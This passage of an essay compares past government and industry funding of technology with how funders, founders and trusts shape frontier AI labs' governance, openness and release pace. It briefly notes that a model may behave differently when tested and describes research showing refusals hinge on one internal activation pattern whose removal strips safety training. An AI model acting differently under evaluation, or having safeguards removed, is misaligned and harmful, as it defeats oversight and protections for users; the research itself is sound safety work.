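Inventors built more on Bell's patents in almost every field except telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit. AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other companies, so competitors could use Bell's inventions but had few customers for the equipment they made. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2020, and also found that the gains in other fields lasted.

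The government opened Bell's patents by enforcing the law, although the part of government that bought Bell's research worked to protect the company's monopoly.

### What the Pentagon did for computer security

Time-sharing created a new danger for the military, because people with different security clearances could now use the same machine. The Pentagon asked a group led by Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, to study it. Ware's 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, concluded that no existing technology could protect secrets on a computer that was open to uncleared users. (The Pentagon kept the report itself classified until 1975.)

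Over the next decade, the armed forces paid experts to break into their own systems, usually with success, and funded research on designs that would be harder to break. This work led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, called the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1. A system at the modest C2 level had to identify each user and log what they did. To earn an A1, a company also had to give a mathematical argument that its design enforced the security rules. Government evaluators checked the evidence, so a company couldn't grade itself.

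The military deserves credit for funding such demanding work, which commercial buyers had shown little interest in supporting. But evaluations could take years, and by then customers wanted a newer product. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a system to the A1 standard and canceled it in 1990 before making any sales. Even government offices often bought ordinary systems. The buyers who wrote the standard were too small a share of the market to make systems built to it profitable.

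The Orange Book also concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance, which was the military's main worry. It did less to address attacks that stopped a computer from working. In 1988 a program written by a graduate student spread across the internet and disabled an estimated 6,000 machines. Within weeks, ARPA, by then called DARPA, funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents.

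In cryptography, the military often worked against public security. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, has said he worked with the NSA on a secure version in the 1970s but couldn't share its technology with colleagues because it was classified. The public internet went without standard encryption for years. In the early 1970s, British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most online purchases. It kept the invention secret until 1997, so academics in the US had to invent it independently.

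The NSA both strengthened and weakened the US government's encryption standard of 1977. It helped protect the design from a form of attack that outside researchers didn't publish until around 1990. It also pushed for a short key, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a key in under three days. US export rules required even weaker encryption in many products sold abroad. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed those rules, researchers found that attackers could still get many websites to use the weaker encryption.

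An agency that both defends and attacks computers has conflicting incentives when it finds a security flaw, because fixing the flaw protects its own side, while hiding it helps the agency spy on the other side. The same conflict would arise if an intelligence agency found a way around an AI model's safeguards.

### When suppliers lend to their customers

AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. A new law had opened local telephone service to competition, and dozens of young companies wanted equipment they couldn't afford. Lucent and its rivals lent them the money to buy it. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual sales.

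Winstar, one of Lucent's borrowers, had a credit line that could reach $2 billion. It went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had used its power as lender to make Winstar buy equipment long before it needed any, which raised Lucent's reported sales. No one has yet shown that a supplier's financing gave it this kind of control over an AI lab.

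Many other borrowers also failed. Lucent lost both the loans and the future orders, cut tens of thousands of jobs and shrank Bell Labs. Telephone bills had funded the lab's research for decades, but that research now depended on a supplier whose customers couldn't pay.

Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees also equals about a quarter of its annual sales, at its latest quarterly rate. The resemblance is worrying, but Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, and AI companies are short of compute, whereas the telephone companies had laid far more fiber than anyone could use. If demand for AI did collapse, the damage could last longer in one respect, because chips that sit idle for five years will be worth very little, while new owners were able to use the spare fiber years later.

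### How far the old lessons apply

SAGE cost roughly $1 billion a year for about a decade, or 0.2 percent of the US economy at the time. The $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta may spend this year is more than 2 percent of today's economy, although much of it isn't for frontier AI. ARPA's 1965 computing budget, adjusted for inflation, is less than Anthropic now earns in a day.

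The federal government paid for 64 percent of all US research and development in 1964 and less than half by 1979, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science*. In the Minuteman program, the Air Force paid for testing because it needed its missiles to work. The government now pays for too little of frontier AI to get similar testing just by being a demanding customer. Cloud companies and large businesses buy enough to try, but they may have less reason to, because an AI accident might mostly hurt people outside those companies.

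Some of Apollo's methods transfer to AI better than the incentives do. A buyer or regulator could put inspectors inside a lab, require records of how it trained each model, and treat one alarming failure as evidence about a whole family of models. But a model, unlike a chip, may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo's engineers could also open a failed chip and look for corrosion, while researchers can't yet reliably find the cause of a model's failure by looking inside it. And people who want to misuse a model will search for weaknesses that no standard test covers. A failure rate measured in testing is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than it was about a chip.

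The 1956 decree is an encouraging precedent for people who want governments to open up AI, since it cost the state almost nothing and helped small companies most. But free patents didn't produce competition where AT&T controlled the customers, so free models may not produce much where a few companies control the compute and the main sales channels.

Opening Bell's patents was also safer than releasing a powerful model would be. The patents were already public, and the decree only gave people permission to use them. Anyone who wanted to make transistors still needed a factory, skilled staff and years of practice, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished product.

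## Whether money buys control of a lab

The Air Force got what it wanted from early chip makers without owning any of them, because it bought most of their chips. A funder can gain influence over a frontier lab by holding voting shares, writing conditions into a contract, supplying something the lab can't easily replace, or threatening to stay out of the next funding round.

Funders' influence over a lab is easy to overestimate because funders and managers often want the same thing. If an investor asks a lab to grow faster and its chief executive already planned to, the request did not change the lab's plans. Cases where funders and managers disagreed are the most informative.

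### Anthropic's biggest funders can't vote

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry no vote on ordinary matters, even though Amazon's was worth roughly $220 billion at the offer price in Anthropic's share sale. Zinner reports stakes of 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google, based on the final prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used the preliminary filing. The offer price rose after that filing, so Google got fewer shares for its $10 billion.

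| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
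| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder proposals. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become voting Class A shares, but all the Class A shares together can't outvote the founders. Selling more stock doesn't dilute the founders' share of the vote.

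*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' power. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A shares. The share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special shares. The investors also gave up a board seat. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The new charter reserves no seat for them.

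They may have agreed because such arrangements haven't hurt investors much in the past. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, since founders of promising companies can more easily demand it. But the record gives investors little reason to turn down a popular lab over its voting rules.

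### Can the founders overrule the trust?

Anthropic argued in 2023 that its status as a public benefit corporation let directors weigh the public's interests but did not make them accountable to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this. The trust's power grew in stages, as time passed or the company met fundraising targets, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Raising more money therefore helped increase the power of the trustees, who had no financial stake in the company.

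The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when the company filed its prospectus. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but must first notify a board committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. One of the trust's four choices for the board needs additional approval, so the trust fills only three of the seven seats on its own.

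The trustees can't directly block a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to work through the directors they elect, and it is unclear whether a disputed release would reach the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring that disputed releases go to the board. The trust does get advance notice of some decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

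Critics think even this limited power depends on the founders' consent. Mowshowitz writes that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably do this through their Class E shares, which Anthropic had planned as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Before the new share classes existed, a legal paper discussed by Fortune (2026) objected that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

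The seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which by a rough calculation gives them another 7 percent of the general vote, or about 57 percent in total. That is enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds vote, so it matters a great deal which one is required. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that allows the trust to be overridden, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

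If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's outside funders still don't control it, because Amazon and Google can't vote and the public can't outvote the founders. Money could instead influence the company through its staff, who could help overrule its trust. They might want to if the trust delayed an important model, because the delay could cut the value of their shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens this motive for them but doesn't remove it.

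### OpenAI's first donors

OpenAI has had a much wider range of funders than Anthropic, and more disputes with them. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in announced pledges. By its own account, it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. Emails that both sides have released show how Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, had tried to gain control of it. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed they needed billions of dollars for compute, far more than donors were likely to give. They discussed a for-profit company with Musk, who wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence.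 Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

According to OpenAI, Musk withheld money during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. Musk left the board in February 2018 without getting control. Withholding the money failed because OpenAI was still small enough for one other rich person to pay its bills.

Brockman's private notes from 2017, which the court later unsealed in the lawsuit, show that OpenAI's leaders were already considering a for-profit company without Musk, so new investors did not have to persuade them to consider one.

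### Microsoft and the capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell stakes to investors but limited the investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept control of the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. OpenAI's managers designed the structure to attract such investments, but Microsoft did not impose it.

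Microsoft's demands were commercial. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got the right to use OpenAI's technology in its products. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, even after its promised investment grew to about $13 billion. OpenAI's managers accepted the exclusivity to get Microsoft's computers, and later spent years negotiating their way out of it.

Britain's competition authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control it. It had earlier found that Google did not have even that much influence over Anthropic.

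### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this. Microsoft could not vote on the decision and learned of it only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and soon to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Messages released in Musk's lawsuit show that Microsoft executives gave Altman their opinions of candidates for the new board.

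Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable because Microsoft had the computers and a license to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of their work there. The employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company.

But most of the staff seem to have wanted Altman back anyway, so it is hard to say how much Microsoft's money affected the outcome. Microsoft also did not get everything it might have wanted. Altman and Brockman initially lost their board seats, one director who had voted for the firing stayed, and Microsoft received only a non-voting seat, which it gave up the following July.

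An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had led to Altman's firing. Sutskever, who voted to remove him, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had considered doing so for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to colleagues. So the crisis, which people often describe as a defeat of safety by money, is better evidence about the power of a nonprofit board. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it couldn't keep the lab running if the staff had somewhere else to go.

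### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's next investors put governance conditions in writing. Those who joined its $6.6 billion round in 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more ordinary for-profit company within two years. Under SoftBank's 2025 agreement, OpenAI would get $20 billion instead of $40 billion if it had not restructured by the end of that year.

Investors wanted normal shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI's managers wanted these too, because they expected to raise far more money. In December 2024 the managers proposed a plan in which the nonprofit would also give up control of the company. Since investors and managers wanted much the same thing, the $20 billion condition probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction.

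The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce the laws on charities, and OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and SoftBank still went ahead with its investment.

The final deal, in October 2025, removed the profit caps and turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the corporation, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI had given it a strong position in the talks. In return for Microsoft's consent, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, though Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first.

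Stokel-Walker describes the conditions that California obtained. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety and security committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

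But most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes.

The 2026 investors put in far more money than any before them, but they don't appear to have changed who appoints the directors. Amazon's known demand was access to OpenAI's business. Outsiders can't rule out other rights because OpenAI's S-1 is still confidential. If OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. In that case, investors could bring about a change in control by offering too low a price, even if they never asked for the change.

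### What the cloud contracts contain

Most agreements between cloud companies and labs are secret, but in January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three of the biggest partnerships after demanding documents from the companies. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

The contracts gave the cloud companies stakes in the labs, a share of revenue, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. The cloud companies could also get sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't.

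A right to be consulted is weaker than a veto, but it lets a funder object before a decision is final. Information rights are unusually valuable to these investors because they build competing models. The staff described many of the terms only generally, so readers can't match each right to a particular lab. The staff were studying competition, and their report doesn't show whether anyone used these rights to hurry or delay a model.

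Anthropic's prospectus gives more recent examples. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, according to Zinner. The deal rewards Anthropic for choosing AMD's hardware but isn't directly tied to what Anthropic does with its models. Contracts can also protect a lab from its investors. Under Google's purchase agreement, if the full purchase would have taken Google past an ownership limit, Google would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest of its money.

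A supplier doesn't need any of these rights to have power over a lab that can't replace it. In June PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off xAI's computers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That is at most four months of the rent Anthropic pays xAI, though the estimate assumes another supplier has spare chips. Neither Google nor Amazon, Anthropic's larger suppliers, has publicly threatened to cut it off.

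### Founders who control the parent company

Investors have even less formal power at the other leading US labs. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes but a much smaller share of its stock. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and Musk controls SpaceX through a similar structure.

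In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by 20 percent, reduce capital expenditure and limit spending on virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta dismissed 13 percent of its staff, and it then trimmed its spending plans. Zuckerberg was already looking for savings, so the letter didn't cause all of these cuts. Meta kept spending heavily on virtual reality, because investors could not force Zuckerberg to make cuts he strongly opposed.

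A founder with this much power can protect a lab from impatient shareholders but can just as easily ignore its safety staff. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status in 2024, apparently without announcing it.

Google DeepMind shows how little bargaining power a lab has when one parent company pays for everything. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind had no other funder and could not easily leave with its technology.

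### Protections that no one has tested

The protections that held relied on more than a charter. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had plenty of other income. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 because two state governments could sue the company. In 2023, OpenAI's board had only its legal powers, which weren't enough.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has publicly stopped a release that management wanted. Perhaps managers have never proposed one that these bodies thought too dangerous, or perhaps private objections were enough. Blocking a release would be harder at a lab that is short of cash, has a better model ready than any rival's, and pays its staff in shares that are losing value. Anthropic, with more than $240 billion in hand, may not be in that position for years. OpenAI could be there much sooner if investors stop covering its losses.

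## Whether the funder decides how open a lab is

Even a funder that can't outvote a lab's founders may affect how much the lab shares. For example, an investor who hopes to profit from selling access to a model has a reason to object if the lab gives the model away. But a lab can be open in several ways, and a funder may favor one and oppose another.

### Three kinds of openness

A lab can release a model's weights, publish research on how it built the model, or disclose the model's risks and the results of its safety tests. Many labs do one of these without the others. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they had made public about their main models:

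| Model | Weights | Facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

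*Share of the available points in each area. "Facts about the model" covers things like its size and design.*

Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but disclosed less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept theirs closed.

Open and closed labs have commercial reasons to disclose different things. Anyone who downloads an open model can see its size and design, so its developer loses nothing by describing them. Describing its dangers is more awkward, because the developer can't fix or withdraw downloaded copies, and people harmed by the model could use the test results in court. A closed lab can publish the same kind of results to reassure business customers without giving rivals the model. Disclosing training data is a problem for both, since authors can sue over it, as they did in a case Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

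The law can also encourage one kind of openness while requiring less of another. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, although Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

Labs don't have to choose, as IBM and xAI show. IBM released its weights and disclosed almost everything else, while xAI did neither.

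Open weights let outside safety researchers look inside a model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, none of which they can do with a lab's own reports. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that each model's refusals of harmful requests depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. The finding was valuable evidence that safety training can be shallow, but it also gave everyone a cheap way to remove that training, because a model without the pattern mostly stops refusing.

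A lab that finds a flaw like this in a closed model can change the model, watch for misuse or suspend customers, but it can do none of these things to a copy on someone else's computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the model runs on two Apple desktop machines and had extra safety training before its release. Meta also recommends adding other safeguards around the model, but users can leave them out. It published detailed test results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but it can't take the model back if that report describes a serious danger.

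### What each funder should want

A company usually gains when the things its customers need alongside its product get cheaper. A chip seller should therefore like free models, since everyone who runs one needs chips. It has less reason to give away a model good enough to hurt the labs that buy most of its chips.

A cloud company could favor either closed or open models. If it has exclusive rights to sell a popular closed model, customers who want that model have to buy from it. Without exclusive rights, it would rather host cheap open models than pay a lab a large share of each sale. The theory that funders decide how open a lab is therefore predicts both secrecy and openness from cloud companies, so their behavior is little help in testing it.

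Investors in a company that sells models want it to have something scarce to sell. But a young lab may give models away to attract users, and openness also helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese news outlet in 2024 that releasing research and models earned the company respect and attracted talented people.

A company that doesn't make its money from selling models can afford to give them away, and may do so to hurt rivals that can't. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue.

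States may want different things. A free model that carries a country's name brings prestige. A model that a country's own institutions can run and modify makes it less dependent on foreign companies. A military that wants an advantage over others will prefer secrecy.

Universities and nonprofits mostly want to publish, as the academics whom ARPA funded did.

### Labs that changed course without changing funders

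Meta is the best test because advertising has paid for its models throughout. It released the weights of its Llama models for years. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, although it hoped to open later versions, according to Quartz (2026). *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta then began charging outside developers for access to its models for the first time.

In August, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

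Two months later, Meta announced Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). Meta plans to keep the model closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Three days after announcing Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has the weights of the older Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

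Even that release came with conditions. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) explains that companies making more than $20 million a month need a separate license to use the model in their products. Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use rules, and the license covers the model's output as well. Lambert, who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, expects many users to ignore these terms.

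So Meta's funder stayed the same while its openness changed. It became more protective when it had a model that people might pay for.

Amazon moved in the opposite direction. Its main model in 2025, Nova Premier, was closed, but in December 2026 it released Ergo, its first open-weight model built in-house (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). Amazon (2026) says customers wanted control over their AI. Amazon can also make money from the free model, because although people can download Ergo and run it anywhere, it hopes they will rent its machines. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a special version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 tokens (pieces of words) a second, about five times as many as Amazon's standard service.

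Mistral has relied on investors since it began. It gave away its first model in 2023 and kept its flagship Medium 3 closed in 2025, but by December 2026 it had released the weights of Large 4, a much larger model. Investors' desire for a scarce product doesn't explain the Large 4 release.

### Funders who back both kinds of lab

Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. In 2025 it also pledged $77 million to help the Allen Institute build open models, and it has invested in Reflection, a US startup whose first model, Beam, has open weights. This is what the theory predicts for a chip seller. But Nvidia has promised or paid $40 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic this year, about 500 times its pledge to the Allen Institute. Both labs keep their best models closed, and Nvidia sells chips whether models are open or closed.

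Nvidia's own open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, isn't much of a threat to its customers. It solved 4 percent of the tasks in Amazon's internal coding test, while Ergo solved 65 percent. Nvidia may be avoiding competition with the labs that buy its chips, or it may have built the model for other uses.

Abu Dhabi's government also backs both open and closed labs. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models in the world, after publishing part of the model's training data. Through MGX, the government owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A small country gets attention from releasing an open model, and it may get profit and access from owning part of a closed lab.

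Chinese labs have different funders but make similar choices. DeepSeek relies on a hedge fund, while Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, relies on private investors. Both have released the weights of strong models, as have Alibaba and Z.ai. Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam.

These labs all started behind the American leaders. Foreign companies may not want to send their data to a Chinese server, but they can run an open model on their own machines. Some of the labs have become more restrictive as they improved. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen model of 2025 closed. Kimi's developers now want a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to their model.

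Two projects release much more than any of these companies. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training recipe and the means to reconstruct its training data. The Allen Institute releases the same for OLMo, plus versions of the model saved during training, so researchers can study how its abilities develop. The institute began with donations from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and the US National Science Foundation has pledged it $75 million.

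| Developer or model | Main funder | Weights | Training data | Disclosure score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Best models closed | Private | 35 |
| Anthropic | Customers, earlier investors | Closed | Private | 46 |
| Google | Advertising | Best models closed | Private | 41 |
| Meta | Advertising | Best model closed, older one open | Private | 31 |
| Amazon | Shopping, cloud, advertising | Ergo open | Private | 39 |
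| Nvidia | Chip sales | Open | Much of it public | Declined |
| Mistral | Investors | Large 4 open | Private | 18 |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Open | Private | 32 |
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud | Mostly open | Private | 26 |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi government | Open | Partly public | Not scored |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Open | Public | Not eligible |
| OLMo | Donations and grants | Open | Public | Not eligible |

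*Scores are out of 100 and describe each company's main model in May 2025, so they don't cover Ergo, Muse or Large 4. The index covers only companies.*

### What the Transparency Index measures

The index is the most careful comparison available of what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company: 34 were about what went into the model, such as data, labor and compute; 30 were about the model itself, including its risks; and 36 were about how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Releasing the weights earns only one point, so the index mostly measures other kinds of openness.

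Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers collected public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then object or publish more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The test was probably responsible for some of that fall, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had published before. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while its weights were still open.

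We learn very little from grouping the scores by funder. Six of the companies got their money from a parent company or another business (IBM, Google, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba), and they averaged 44. The six that relied on investors (Writer, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI) averaged 42. Scores ranged from 26 to 95 in the first group and from 14 to 72 in the second. The remaining company, Midjourney, is funded by subscriptions and scored 14.

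A lab's customers seem to affect its openness more than its investors do. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the other nine averaged 29. The business sellers earned about five times as many points on questions about data, compute and other inputs. A corporate buyer can refuse to sign until it gets answers about data and safeguards, but few people with a $20 subscription will do that.

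Effort could explain part of this gap, since all four business sellers wrote their own reports. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own, and they averaged only 36.

The more serious problem is that the three top scorers weren't competing at the frontier. IBM said its model cost about $10 million, and Writer said its own cost $7 million to $8 million. Anthropic now spends $10 million on compute in a little over two hours. IBM's training methods are worth less to a rival than Anthropic's, so IBM loses less by publishing them. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably used the most compute were also the most secretive about it.

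Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. That fits the wide range within each group, but it doesn't explain why IBM and xAI choose differently.

### Does a lab's competitive position matter more?

The strongest models are closed whether the money comes from investors, customers or advertising. Amazon compared eight open models with three of the latest closed ones on twelve tests, and a closed model came first on eleven of them. The gap was widest on Amazon's own test of very long coding tasks, where Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 73 percent and the best open model, Ergo, scored 21 percent. Amazon picked the tests and ran many of them itself, but it had no obvious reason to make its own model look worse than its rivals'.

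In most of the cases, labs release the weights of their best model only when another lab has a better one. This pattern accounts for Meta's change of course, Amazon's release of Ergo and the similar choices of Chinese labs with different funders. But some labs that are behind keep their best models closed anyway, as Amazon and Mistral did in 2025. A lab's competitive position therefore helps more in predicting who will withhold their best weights than who will release them.

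The labs explain the pattern differently, saying that their strongest models are too dangerous to release. Either danger or profit could explain the pattern, because the most capable models are also the most profitable to keep closed. Older models help separate the two explanations. The open Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all twelve of Amazon's tests and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eleven, yet both older models remain closed. It is hard to see what harm this still prevents, which suggests that danger isn't the only reason for keeping them closed.

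This evidence isn't conclusive. None of the tests measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the closed models may be better at that. Old weights could also reveal methods that a lab still uses in its new models, which would be a commercial reason for secrecy but not a safety one.

Google has also become less open with its research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that rivals couldn't use them. Google funded the research in both years, but by 2025 it had competitors who could turn a paper into a product within months. There is no good count of what company labs decide not to publish, so the size of this change is unknown.

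OpenAI's founders planned to make it more secretive even while donors were its only funders. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk, its largest donor, agreed.

A lab's funder predicts whether it releases its training data better than its competitive position does. Apertus and OLMo both release theirs, and none of the leading labs does. But Apertus has 70 billion parameters, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion. No university or charity has yet paid for a model that could bring in billions of dollars in sales, so we don't know whether one would give such a model away. A government that owned the world's best model might be even less willing than a company to share it, especially if its armed forces had paid for it.

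## Whether the funder decides how fast models are released

A lab's competitive position is a better predictor than its funder of whether it shares its best model, and the same may be true of how quickly it releases one. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety testers one week with a major model in 2024. One explanation for such haste is that funders want growth and a lab with huge bills needs revenue soon. The other is that a lab would hurry no matter who funded it, because customers and researchers move to whichever lab has the better model.

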